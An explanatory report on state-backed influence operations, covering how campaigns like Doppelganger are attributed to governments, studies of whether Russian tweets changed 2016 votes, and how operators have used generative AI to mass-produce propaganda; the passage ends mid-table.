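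The European Union has tried to restore researchers' access to data through Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, which requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to provide it. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS discussed Article 40 at a conference in September, and Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summed it up as helpful but not a perfect solution.

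One difficulty is that the law never defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms take advantage of this by offering anonymised totals and ready-made datasets. Totals may be enough to study a topic's popularity, but mapping a coordination network requires a record of what each account shared.

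## How is a network traced to a government?

Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated level of confidence, about who runs or directs an operation. Evidence that accounts act together isn't enough to establish who is behind them. Attribution can involve four separate claims, which news reports often merge into one.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
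| The accounts are coordinated | Shared links, wording, timing or software | Fans and campaigners coordinate too |
| People in a particular country run them | Internet addresses, devices, language, working hours, payments | Operators rent servers abroad, and emigrants speak the language |
| A named organisation runs them | Invoices, domain records, devices shared with known staff, internal files | A contractor may take credit for someone else's work |
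| A government directs them | Records of meetings, orders and funding, court findings, intelligence | A government may only have paid for, approved or welcomed the work |

Technical data held by platforms are most useful for identifying the country a network operates from. DiResta writes that Twitter could use such data to conclude with confidence that a network operated from China, but could not always tell from them who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it.

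### Tracing Doppelganger to Russia

The most detailed public attribution concerns Doppelganger, a campaign that used copied news sites and was linked to Russia's Social Design Agency (SDA). An FBI agent set out the evidence in the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), part of a request for court permission to seize 32 web domains.

Part of the evidence was that four customers of American companies, apparently using false identities, had leased domains that imitated the addresses of news outlets. All four had imitated *Der Spiegel*, and three had also imitated *Bild*, which suggested that they worked together.

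The customers connected through rented servers, in one case through at least three layers of them, so their internet addresses did not reveal where they were. Most of their logins roughly matched business hours in Moscow, but this is weak evidence on its own because Istanbul and Nairobi are on the same time. One customer leased domains between 4:22 a.m. and 6:08 p.m. Moscow time, or 9:22 a.m. to 11:08 p.m. in Beijing.

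The FBI traced the cryptocurrency payments to an account whose owner had provided Russian identity documents and had logged in only from Russian internet addresses. When American investigators interviewed him in March 2024, he said he moved money for other people without dealing with them directly or knowing where it came from. Investigators could therefore trace the payments to Russia but could not identify the client from them.

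### From Russia to a company

SDA's own records connected it to the websites. The FBI had at least 27 invoices for translations that listed file names that appeared to match headlines on the copied sites. One invoice from December 2023 included the file name "Middle East Coalition of US Allies Crumbles". The fake *Washington Post* had published an article with that headline plus the words "like a House of Cards".

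Browser cookies, small files that websites store on a device, showed that someone had probably used one device for both an SDA employee's email account and the account of Journalisten Freikorps, a sham German news brand.

SDA also kept a summary of 15 publications about Doppelganger and described them as foreign efforts to counter "our narratives". The agent read this as an admission. SDA also had invoices for translating the campaign's articles. The summary alone would prove little, because a public relations firm might claim a notorious campaign to impress clients, but that motive would not explain the invoices.

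### From the company to the Kremlin

Ilya Gambashidze, the head of SDA, took notes on at least 20 meetings of the Presidential Administration, Vladimir Putin's executive office, between April 2022 and April 2023. The notes often mention "SVK", whom the FBI identified as Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. SVK proposed themes and commented on other people's ideas. According to the notes, he withdrew his agreement to a plan covering five countries in July 2022, and the group decided to concentrate on Germany.

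These notes are strong evidence of government direction, because Gambashidze apparently wrote them for his own use and had little reason to exaggerate. But the FBI inferred who SVK was from the initials and the context. The affidavit also only had to show probable cause, a much lower standard than for a criminal conviction, and courts normally rule on such warrants without hearing from the other side.

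Senior officials went further than the affidavit. In the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation*, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said the companies had acted "at Putin's direction". Attorney General Merrick Garland cited a planning document "created by the Kremlin". The affidavit describes the plans for the American election as SDA's records and names Kiriyenko as the official in charge. It also quotes a note that participants had "reported to the President about the project". Putin may well have approved the project, but a report to him does not show that he directed it.

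### What the leaks added

Later that month, European news organisations began publishing stories based on thousands of internal SDA files. An anonymous source had told journalists that someone had hacked the company, according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Ukrinform's *Putin’s troll factory leak exposes Russian campaign to undermine Ukraine, manipulate EU* reports that European intelligence sources considered the files authentic. *Leaked Files from Putin’s Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) notes that the files correspond with the FBI's evidence. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because some documents appear in both sets and may have come from the same hack.

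A second leak, which journalists published in May 2026, is a better test. It includes screenshots from a chat system that SDA staff shared with Kremlin officials, where everyone used a pseudonym. A leaked spreadsheet identifies one user as Sofia Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) reports that Zakharova demanded to know why Gambashidze, the head of SDA, had taken notes at closed meetings. If the message is real, he did take notes, and a Kremlin official could demand an explanation from him. In another message, she said they were waiting for "the go-ahead from SVK".

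People who leak documents choose what to release, and they can mix forgeries with real files. One file in the second leak describes an operation in September 2025 that left pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. This file would have been particularly hard to forge because it includes photographs of the heads, taken before the attack, that had never been made public. A Serbian court separately convicted three men and found that Russian intelligence had directed them.

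The leak is less clear about which organisation did what, because many of the files have no obvious author. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* (2026) uses an internal report to link SDA to a false story that Ukraine's president had bought his mother a flat in the Burj Khalifa. The research group gnidaproject, in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, attributes what seems to be the same report to Storm-1516, the operation that invents scandals. The group also suspects that Zakharova's contact in the chat, "Edward Bernays", is connected to Russian military intelligence, the GRU, partly because he discussed sabotage similar to earlier GRU operations. In this case, the evidence that the Kremlin coordinated the work is stronger than the evidence of who carried it out.

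### When the employer remains unknown

OpenAI could say less about who ran "Tech and Tariffs", the group of ChatGPT accounts that produced cartoons about American trade policy. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese and hid their locations. They asked ChatGPT to assess the risks from protests, petitioners and crowds in Shanghai, which are typical concerns of China's public security system. A police officer, a city official or a contractor might make such requests. OpenAI concluded that the accounts probably supported activities "aligned with" the Communist Party's interests, but said it couldn't establish which institution the operators belonged to.

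OpenAI was cautious about linking "Tech and Tariffs" to an earlier Chinese operation. An X account in the campaign had posted images of the Philippine president that accounts in the earlier operation had already shared, but OpenAI did not treat this as conclusive, since anyone can copy a picture. It learned more about the operators of "Data Center Bandwagon", who probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. But that doesn't show that any of those governments ordered the posts about data centres.

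### Grouping activity before naming anyone

Investigators can track an operation for years without knowing who runs it. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, does this with "information manipulation sets". Each set groups the behaviour, tools, techniques and resources that analysts presume come from the same actor, even if they don't know who that is. Microsoft's "Storm" numbers serve a similar purpose.

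Suppose analysts find 40 imitation news sites that use the same server and page design, and the same accounts promote them all. They can name the group, add new incidents to it and warn platforms without accusing a government. If an invoice later identifies the operator, they can attribute the earlier incidents too. But if two unrelated clients had hired the same web designer, analysts could wrongly attribute one client's sites to the other.

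The EEAS recorded 540 incidents in 2025 and attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China. It left the other 65%, about 350 incidents, unattributed. These showed signs of coordination with channels linked to Russia or China, so the EEAS suspects the two countries of involvement in more incidents than it attributes to them.

These percentages don't represent all influence operations worldwide. The EEAS doesn't monitor every region or language, and 88% of the material it recorded came from X, partly because data from X were easier to get. It attributed no incidents to Iran, although Meta has removed more networks from Iran than from China.

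### The Hamilton 68 dispute

Hamilton 68 was a public dashboard that tracked about 600 Twitter accounts "linked to Russian influence efforts online". The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund in Washington, ran it from August 2017 to December 2018. Visitors could see which hashtags, subjects and links were popular among the accounts, but not the accounts' names.

From the beginning, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* explained that Russia did not control all of the listed accounts. The researchers had looked for openly pro-Russian users, users who helped spread the same disinformation as Russian state media, and bots that promoted such accounts. Some people on the list might not have known they were part of a pro-Russian network. The researchers estimated that at least 98% of the accounts were relevant to the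 network, whether or not Russia controlled them, and that no more than about 12 were irrelevant.

Journalists and politicians often ignored this distinction and blamed Russian bots for hashtags that appeared on the Hamilton 68 dashboard. Twitter privately investigated the dashboard's list of accounts, and the journalist Matt Taibbi published some of its findings in January 2023 in Racket News' *Move Over, Jayson Blair*. Only 36 of the 644 accounts were registered in Russia, and many of those were associated with the state broadcaster RT. The Washington Times (2023) quoted an email in which Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety, complained that Hamilton 68 wrongly treated "legitimate right-leaning accounts" as Russian bots. In Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68*, Taibbi called the project a sham.

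The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied in its *Fact Sheet* that the team had never chosen accounts for being Russian bots and had repeatedly corrected journalists who said it had. Genuine Americans were on the list because they had promoted or engaged with Russian propaganda, and some of those Taibbi named had contributed to RT. The Alliance also defended its data on #releasethememo, a hashtag popular with conservatives. Twitter later found more than 5,000 mentions of the hashtag by accounts it had tied to foreign operations. But the Alliance said that even at the time it had described the Russian-linked share of the hashtag's use as "very, very small".

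The published warnings make it hard to call the project a deliberate fraud. But the evidence for most of the accounts showed only similar behaviour and shared themes, and the phrase "linked to Russian influence" encouraged readers to assume more. Twitter's registration data don't establish who ran the accounts either, because Russian operators often disguise their location. The Alliance's original methodology mentions a manual review of the final list, but its fact sheet acknowledges that the team did not individually review or verify every account.

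The Alliance kept the list secret to avoid accusing anyone wrongly and to stop the accounts from changing their behaviour, so outsiders couldn't check it. The Alliance's next dashboard tracked only accounts that openly belonged to governments or state media.

### False flags and proxies

A false flag operation is designed to put the blame on someone else. In Germany, vandals blocked the exhaust pipes of hundreds of cars with foam and left stickers saying "Be greener!", apparently to implicate the Green Party. In the leaked chats, "Edward Bernays" sent Zakharova a news story about the vandalism and wrote that the press was "writing about us".

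Another leaked plan proposed desecrating a monument to Charles de Gaulle in Paris in the name of Ukrainian nationalists. The planners expected the police to catch the vandals, so they specified that the vandals must believe they were working for a charity founded by Ukraine's first lady. Vandals who confessed honestly would then have wrongly implicated Ukraine. The attack apparently never took place.

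Evidence is more convincing when it is hard to fake. Anyone can write in Russian, work Moscow hours or use a Russian email service, but forging months of invoices that match articles already online would take much more effort.

Hiring proxies can have a similar effect to a false flag, because the people who do the work may not know who is paying them. Some apparent proxies may not be working for anyone. In one leaked message, Zakharova claimed she had arranged for a retired American general to place experts in Israeli media. Laine and colleagues report that the files don't show whether the general knew whom he was dealing with, and he told them he had no formal relationship with any Russian entity.

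### When is it worth naming the culprit?

Naming the organisation can give a government legal powers. Because the United States had imposed sanctions on SDA in March 2024, the US Department of Justice could argue that paying American companies for domains on SDA's behalf broke sanctions law and amounted to money laundering. Without the link to SDA, it would have had to rely on trademark law, which covered only some of the domains. EU sanctions also require a named target, and all member states must agree to them.

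But publishing the evidence shows operators what they need to fix. According to the leaked chats, by June 2025 SDA was disconnecting webcams and microphones from office laptops and planning to switch to Russian-made VPNs. Governments may also lose a source of intelligence. Zakharova's questions assumed that a foreign intelligence agency had broken into SDA's network, and an agency with that access might prefer to keep watching rather than publish what it found.

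An official accusation can even help the operators if they are contractors whose client judges them by the attention they get. SDA's summary of the publications about Doppelganger presented them as evidence that the project's "effectiveness" worried Western countries. The report on the pigs' heads ended with a long list of news articles.

Exposure does not appear to have stopped SDA. The German Marshall Fund's *DOJ vs. Doppelganger* argued in 2024 that American countermeasures had not deterred the country's adversaries, and the second leak covers SDA operations from 2025 and plans for 2026. Exposure may still make SDA's work harder or warn the people SDA targets.

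Governments also have domestic reasons to blame foreigners, as the argument over American data centres showed, and the public often can't check intelligence assessments. This matters most when an election is at stake, as in Romania in 2024, when the constitutional court annulled a presidential vote on disputed evidence.

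## Do these campaigns change opinions or votes?

The best studies of the Russian Internet Research Agency's tweets have found no measurable effect on Americans' opinions or votes. But they cover one operation on one platform, and they can't show how the emails that Russian military intelligence stole affected the 2016 election. A recent experiment found that people's views shift a little after they spend months watching influencers they trust.

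To measure a campaign's effect, researchers need to know who saw its posts, what those people thought beforehand, and what they would have thought without seeing them. The cleanest method would be to show propaganda to randomly chosen voters before an election, but that would be unethical, so researchers have relied on surveys that happened to be running while the Russian accounts were active.

### Who received the Russian tweets

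*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) used a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling company YouGov questioned them in several waves between April and late October 2016, then asked after the election how they had voted. They had shared their account names, so the researchers could collect the posts of everyone the respondents followed, 1.2 billion in all, and look for accounts that Twitter later identified as Russian.

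About 63% of American Twitter users had at least one Russian tweet in their feed during the eight months before the election, which would be roughly 32 million people. But the most exposed 1% of respondents, about 15 people, received 70% of the Russian tweets, and the most exposed 10% received 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the median respondent received none.

| Source of posts | Average number per respondent per day, last month of the campaign | Share received by the most exposed 1% |
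| --- | --- | --- |
| National news media | 106 | 24% |
| Politicians and candidates | 35 | 37% |
| Russian accounts | 4 | 70% |

Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian tweets as Democrats or independents did. Most of these Republicans would have voted for Trump anyway. Few people followed a Russian account, and by election day, 75% to 80% of the tweets reached people because an ordinary user had retweeted them.

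### Attitudes and votes in 2016

Respondents gave their opinions on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border and a ban on Muslims travelling to the United States. They also said where Trump and Clinton stood on each issue, which showed how far apart they thought the candidates were. Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers in April and October. People who had received more Russian tweets did not move towards Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart.

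A study can miss a real effect, so the researchers also calculated how large an effect their data could rule out. For all but one of the 18 measures, they ruled out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. A change of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile. Smaller shifts in attitude remain possible.

The result for votes is more precise. The researchers used their statistical model to compare the actual election with one in which nobody had received a Russian tweet. The tweets were associated with a drop of 0.18 percentage points in voting for Trump, with a 90% interval from a drop of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

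They compare this with Wisconsin, which Trump won by 0.77 points. Clinton needed Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin to win the presidency, and Wisconsin's margin was the widest of the three. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so about 0.39% of Wisconsin's voters would have had to switch. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else, the required switch among them comes to:

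0.39% ÷ 0.21 ≈ 1.8%

That is more than twice the upper bound of the researchers' interval. If Wisconsin's Twitter users resembled the survey's respondents, the tweets alone almost certainly didn't decide the election.

### What the survey could have missed

The estimates depend heavily on about 15 people, mainly committed Republicans, who received most of the tweets. The same tweets might have affected undecided voters differently. An average can also hide an effect in a small group, such as the Black voters the agency urged not to vote.

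The researchers could see which tweets were available to each person, but not which ones the person read. They also did not assign the tweets at random. Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes the influence of fixed traits such as upbringing, but another change during the campaign could still have masked an effect.

The study also covers only Twitter, though the agency drew more engagement on Facebook and far more on Instagram. Joshua Tucker, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets in the 2016 U.S. Election* that it could not account for people who saw a Russian tweet in a news article or on Facebook. He stressed that it does not address the stolen emails.

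### Two studies of 2017

In an earlier paper, *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,239 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, first in October 2017 and again a month later. Unlike Eady's survey, theirs asked how people felt about the other party, including whether they would be unhappy if a relative married one of its supporters. Those feelings are closer to the discord the agency was trying to cause.

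People who liked, retweeted, followed or otherwise came into contact with the agency's accounts between the surveys did not change significantly on any of six measures. But the main comparison included only 44 such people, so only a fairly large effect would have stood out. A longer comparison, from February 2016 to April 2018, included 213 people but only one question, about how liberal or conservative they were. Their answers did not change significantly either, even among people who had interacted with the accounts three or more times.

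The strongest predictor of contact with the agency was following mostly political accounts from one's own side. Bail and colleagues suggest that the agency may have failed to polarise Americans because it mostly reached people who were already polarised. Even among the people it reached, the agency accounted for only about 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets on Twitter.

Data from web browsers also suggest a small audience. *Analysis of Strategy and Spread of Russia-sponsored Content in the US* (Spangher, Ranade and colleagues, 2018) used anonymised records from Microsoft's browsers for the first seven months of 2017. On an average day, about 1 in 40,000 users clicked on one of the agency's tweets, Facebook groups or websites. Even if nobody clicked twice, this would add up to about 1 in 190 users over the whole period. After clicking, people did not visit news, extreme news or political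 donation sites significantly more or less during the same browsing session.

These records start after the election, and they leave out phone apps and posts that people read without clicking on them. Some of the agency's efforts also did better than the average suggests. One petition that the researchers attribute to it, to list the Ku Klux Klan as a terrorist organisation, gained about 65,000 supporters.

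### Signs of an effect

Two other studies do suggest an effect, although neither is strong evidence. Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) used the agency's days off as a natural experiment in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*. The agency's tweeting fell by 35% on Russian public holidays, which should have no other connection with American politics. On PredictIt, an American betting market, the Republicans' chance of winning the 2016 election was about one percentage point lower on those days, and the Democrats' chance was about one point higher.

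This is a clever way to look for effects that spread beyond the people who saw the tweets. But it rests on only 15 holidays, and betting prices measure what gamblers expect rather than how people intend to vote. A price that dips on the holiday probably reflects that day's online conversation, since it seems unlikely that voters changed their minds because of a Russian holiday and then changed them back. Almond and colleagues found no similar effect on early odds for the 2020 election or on the general mood of English-language tweets.

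Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact by Russia's Internet Research*, studied people whom Russia's Internet Research Agency had mentioned, replied to and retweeted. After first contact, they tweeted more and mentioned both Trump and Clinton more often, and most groups of them wrote more negatively. They also differed from a random sample of users. But the agency chose whom to contact, and it may well have picked people who were already becoming more involved in politics. The researchers say they found a correlation and did not try to establish its cause.

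### The few accounts that found an audience

Many foreign networks have almost no audience to persuade. Most tweets from the six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterms got no likes, though *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, by DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, describes some exceptions.

"Alicia Smith", an account in one of the Iran-linked networks, had 24,319 followers, and several dozen of its tweets drew more than 5,000 reactions each. It had joined a community of Trump's opponents who promised to follow one another back. Its network had only 16 accounts but collected about 1.36 million likes.

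Another Iran-linked account, 10Votes81, posed as a progressive campaign group and endorsed candidates. It had only 2,244 followers, but a candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook, and John Fetterman, a Senate candidate, replied with thanks for its support. A Washington television station quoted its tweet about a voting-rights event. That quotation would arguably put the account in Category Four of the Breakout Scale, but the candidates' replies were mostly polite and formulaic, and nobody has shown that the account changed any votes.

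Takedowns may partly explain the low engagement. DiResta and colleagues credit Twitter's staff with removing the six networks before they could reach many people. DiResta argues that even failed networks are worth removing because they might otherwise build credibility.

### The case that Russia swung the 2016 election

Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in her 2018 book *Cyberwar* that Russian help was probably, though not certainly, crucial to Trump's victory. Her own institute, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, summarises the argument in *In ‘Cyberwar,’ Jamieson Argues Russians Helped Secure Trump’s Victory*. About 78,000 votes gave Trump his majority in the Electoral College, so even a small effect could have been enough. The agency's posts supported Trump, while the stolen emails changed what the news media covered. Jamieson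 and her colleagues had found that changes in campaign communication affected voters in 2000 and 2008, and she argues that the same probably happened in 2016.

Eady's findings weaken the part of this argument about social media, at least for Twitter, but don't address the emails, which reached voters through newspapers and television. News coverage has a much larger audience than the agency's tweets had, and that audience includes undecided voters.

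Many political scientists doubt that election campaigns matter that much. The New York Journal of Books review of *Cyberwar* describes the sceptical view that everything in the 2016 campaign together moved the popular vote by about a third of a percentage point, and that the rest of the result followed from conditions such as the economy and the parties' existing support. On this view, Trump won mainly because of how his votes were distributed among the states.

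However, a third of a point is a net figure, and large effects in opposite directions can add up to a small one. The recording of Trump talking about women probably hurt him, and the emails of Clinton's campaign chairman probably hurt her, but polls cannot separate the effects of two stories that broke on the same afternoon. Nor can anyone know what reporters would have covered without the emails.

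Jamieson's argument about the emails is therefore plausible but unproven. It is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because the election was so close that many things could have changed the result, such as the weather in Wisconsin, which is Tucker's example.

### Do people copy the accounts they follow?

In *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election*, Piras, Rahmoun and Zheleva (2026) found much larger effects than Eady's, but their results are harder to trust. They collected 52,696 posts from X, Facebook and Reddit and used an AI model to label each one as for or against Russia and Europe. They then asked whether users on X were more likely to express a position if accounts they had previously retweeted had already expressed it.

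Such exposure raised the estimated probability of posting a pro-European message by about 22 percentage points, and of posting an anti-European or anti-Russian one by about 25. The estimate for pro-Russian messages was 52 points, but it is very uncertain because only 21 of the 1,317 posts in that comparison came from users with earlier exposure.

The main difficulty is that people choose whom to retweet. Someone who supports joining the European Union will probably retweet others who support it, and will later post in favour of it whether or not those others had any influence. Researchers call this tendency of similar people to connect homophily. Piras and colleagues tried to correct for it by comparing users whose posts, and whose contacts' posts, were similar in wording and emotion. This helps only if the posts reveal everything relevant about the users' politics, which a few tweets seldom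 do. Effects as large as 22 points suggest that the correction did not remove all the homophily.

The study also measures exposure to posts from anyone, not specifically from a foreign campaign, and pro-Russian posts were rare on all three platforms. About three-quarters of the posts on X were in English, so many of the people posting were probably not Moldovan voters.

### Creators whom people trust

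An experiment avoids the problem of like-minded people finding each other, because the researchers decide who sees what. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election. They encouraged randomly chosen participants to follow five creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. Some participants got progressive political commentators. Others got creators who mostly covered subjects such as food or fashion but sometimes discussed a political issue from a progressive point of view. A comparison group got creators who almost never mentioned politics.

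Simply recommending the creators had only a modest effect on what people watched. The main results come from participants who could earn $20 every two weeks by answering quiz questions about the creators' non-political videos. They watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator.

Following either kind of progressive creator moved people's policy views to the left by about 0.1 standard deviations compared with the non-political group, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. When participants chose causes to donate to, the share choosing liberal over conservative ones rose by about 10 percentage points. Those who followed the political commentators were also several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. Turnout did not change. Part of the gap in views arose because the non-political group became more conservative,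 perhaps because its members spent more time on social media when right-wing material was popular.

These effects are modest, but Chmel and colleagues report that they exceed those of typical campaign messages. Eady's survey could have missed opinion shifts this small. The mostly apolitical creators influenced participants about as much as the commentators did, despite making far fewer political videos, and participants found them more trustworthy. The Internet Research Agency similarly surrounded its political posts with harmless ones, though its fake personas may not have earned the same trust.

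The experiment is most relevant to operations that pay real influencers, as Russia's state broadcaster RT allegedly did in 2023 and 2024. Its results make it more plausible that such payments could buy some influence. But the creators in the experiment were Americans openly promoting progressive views, and most participants who watched them did so because the researchers paid them to. The influencers RT allegedly funded already had followers who presumably agreed with them, and it isn't clear how much the money changed what the influencers said.

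### Harm without persuasion

Some operations can do serious harm without changing public opinion. The Chinese police campaigns against exiled dissidents aimed to frighten or exhaust individuals. If a critic stops posting, thousands of readers may lose a source of news about China, but a survey of voters would not detect it. The best evidence would be interviews with the targets and records of what they posted before and after the harassment.

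A false story can also affect politics through the few people who have power or a large audience. Hendrix notes that Donald Trump Jr., Kellyanne Conway, Michael Flynn and other members of Trump's circle cited or retweeted the agency's fake Tennessee Republican account. Eady's data include such retweets when respondents followed the people who made them, but don't show whether a false story changed what a politician said in a speech or how a legislator voted.

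Storm-1516's invented scandals about Ukraine's president could hurt aid to Ukraine without changing public opinion if a legislator believes one of them, or merely thinks that voters do. This effect is much harder to measure than the number of posts, because researchers would have to find out the legislator's reasons.

#### Fear of interference

People may also lose trust in elections because they overestimate what foreign operators can do. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. Tucker's example is the 2020 election, which Trump falsely said had been stolen. When critics replied that nobody could easily change the result of an American election, Trump's supporters could point out that many of them had spent four years saying Russia had done so.

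Tucker calls this speculation, and he doesn't think the Russians planned it. The Americans who believed that Russia had put Trump in office were mostly Democrats, whereas those who believed that the 2020 election was stolen were mostly Republicans, so one belief can't simply have turned into the other. Trump also had his own reasons to deny that he had lost, and he would probably have done so anyway. The talk of Russian interference may have made his claim easier to believe without causing him to make it.

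Publicity carries a more immediate risk because it can give a failed operation an audience it didn't reach on its own, as X's announcement about the Chinese data-centre posts did. Staying silent is also risky, since people can't guard against an operation they have never heard of. Companies and governments can make publicity less risky by saying how many people an operation reached as well as how many accounts it used.

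## What has generative AI changed so far?

Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, has made propaganda much cheaper to write, translate and illustrate. In experiments, AI-written propaganda persuaded readers about as well as human-written propaganda. There is far less evidence that AI has helped foreign operations reach more people. The widest-reaching operation that OpenAI has uncovered used AI mostly to write reports to the operators' superiors.

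### How often operators use AI

Every network that Meta described in August 2026 had used generative AI in some form. The EEAS found AI in only 147 of the 540 incidents (27%) it recorded in 2025, but that was up from 41 in 2024.

These two figures count different things. Meta counts a whole network even if AI produced only its profile photos, and a network that uses AI can still run some incidents without it. The EEAS warns that its sample doesn't represent all activity, and some of the increase since 2024 may come from analysts looking harder for AI.

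The EEAS probably misses uses of AI that never appear in a post. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the Chinese operators behind the posts about American data centres asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several platforms, and had it extract usernames and format data for spreadsheets.

Operators seem to use AI mostly to produce more material, rather than to tailor messages to particular groups. The EEAS found near-identical texts in many languages and describes the aim as keeping stories in constant circulation, often without a clearly defined audience. Before Germany's 2025 election, Russian accounts shared AI-generated pictures of German landscapes in ruins. Storm-1516 and Operation Overload now routinely use cloned voices in their videos, though the EEAS thinks an average viewer could easily tell that their AI videos are fake.

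### More articles on more subjects

The best evidence on volume comes from DC Weekly, the fake American newspaper that helped spread invented stories about Ukraine's president. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when the site's operators began using a large language model (LLM). They collected the site's archive before the BBC and Clemson University exposed the operation, and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

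Most of these articles were filler that made DC Weekly look like a working newspaper. At first the operators copied articles word for word, largely from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and replaced the original outlet's name with DC Weekly's. On 20 September 2023 the wording suddenly became original, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles that other outlets had published the same day. One article included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its opinions were not necessarily those of Fox News.

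Other notes left in by mistake revealed parts of the operators' instructions. One described an article's "cynical tone" towards the American government and NATO, and another described the text as favouring Republicans. The model also scored other outlets' articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite. A Fox News article about alleged abuses at the American tax agency scored 75.

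After switching to generative AI, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had before. The researchers left the last two months before the switch out of the comparison because output had dropped then, and including them would have made the increase look larger.

To measure variety, Wack and colleagues used a topic model, a statistical method that estimates what share of each article belongs to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy of those shares:

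entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₂₈ ln p₂₈)

Here p₁ is the share of the article that belongs to the first topic, and so on. An article about a single topic scores 0, and the score rises as an article spreads more evenly over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it.

Average entropy rose by more than half, but the change in a typical article was fairly small. With natural logarithms, an article split 92% to 8% between two topics scores about 0.28, and one split 84% to 16% scores about 0.44. Because the researchers calculated entropy for each article and then averaged the results, the increase shows that individual articles mixed more topics, but not necessarily that the whole site covered more of them.

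A second test covered specific subjects. A language model rated from 0 to 1 how strongly each article matched a statement such as "The text mentions guns".

| Subject | June 2023, before AI | October 2023, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The change in sources may matter more than any of these scores. When the operators could only copy articles, they needed ones that already had the slant they wanted, which limited them to a few highly partisan sites. With an LLM, they could rewrite an ordinary news report, or one in Russian, to give it that slant.

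### Why the comparison can't isolate AI

To know how AI affected DC Weekly, researchers would need to know what the site would have published that autumn without it. Its output in the months before it adopted AI is not a reliable guide, because other things may have changed at the same time. For example, whoever paid for the site may have decided to expand it and given the operators a larger budget and more staff as well as an LLM, in which case output would have risen even without AI.

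Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October, less than three weeks after the switch, could also explain the increases in international coverage and mentions of guns. Wack and colleagues adjusted for how much each article discussed Israel and Ukraine, and the increases in coverage of guns and crime remained. But they couldn't adjust for every difference in the news between that summer and autumn.

A test also found a sudden jump in weekly output on the date the site switched to AI. This makes a gradual trend an unlikely explanation, but something else the operators changed that week could have caused the jump. A stronger study would follow several similar sites, only some of which adopted AI.

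It also isn't obvious why having an LLM rewrite articles would let the operators publish more, since copying them takes almost no effort. Automatic scoring may have saved them time in choosing articles, or the wider range of sources may have given them more to choose from. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other internal changes, and that the new mix of subjects may have been an accident.

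### Does AI-written propaganda persuade people?

Wack and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They randomly chose ten DC Weekly articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Each respondent read one of these articles, then rated how much they agreed with its main claim and how credible the website seemed.

Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (P = 0.513). A gap at least that large would appear about half the time even if AI made no difference. The implied margin of error is about 0.036 either way, so a large difference in credibility is unlikely.

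Writers at other outlets wrote most of the older articles, so the AI versions were compared with professional partisan writing. However, the two sets differed in source as well as method, and ten articles from each period is a small sample.

In an earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared AI and human propaganda more directly. They took six short articles from covert campaigns that originated in Russia or Iran. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating its main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as style examples, and had it write three new articles.

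In December 2021, the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person rated the main claims of four of the original articles without reading anything about them, then read articles on the other two subjects and rated those claims. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US-Mexico border.

| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
| --- | --- |
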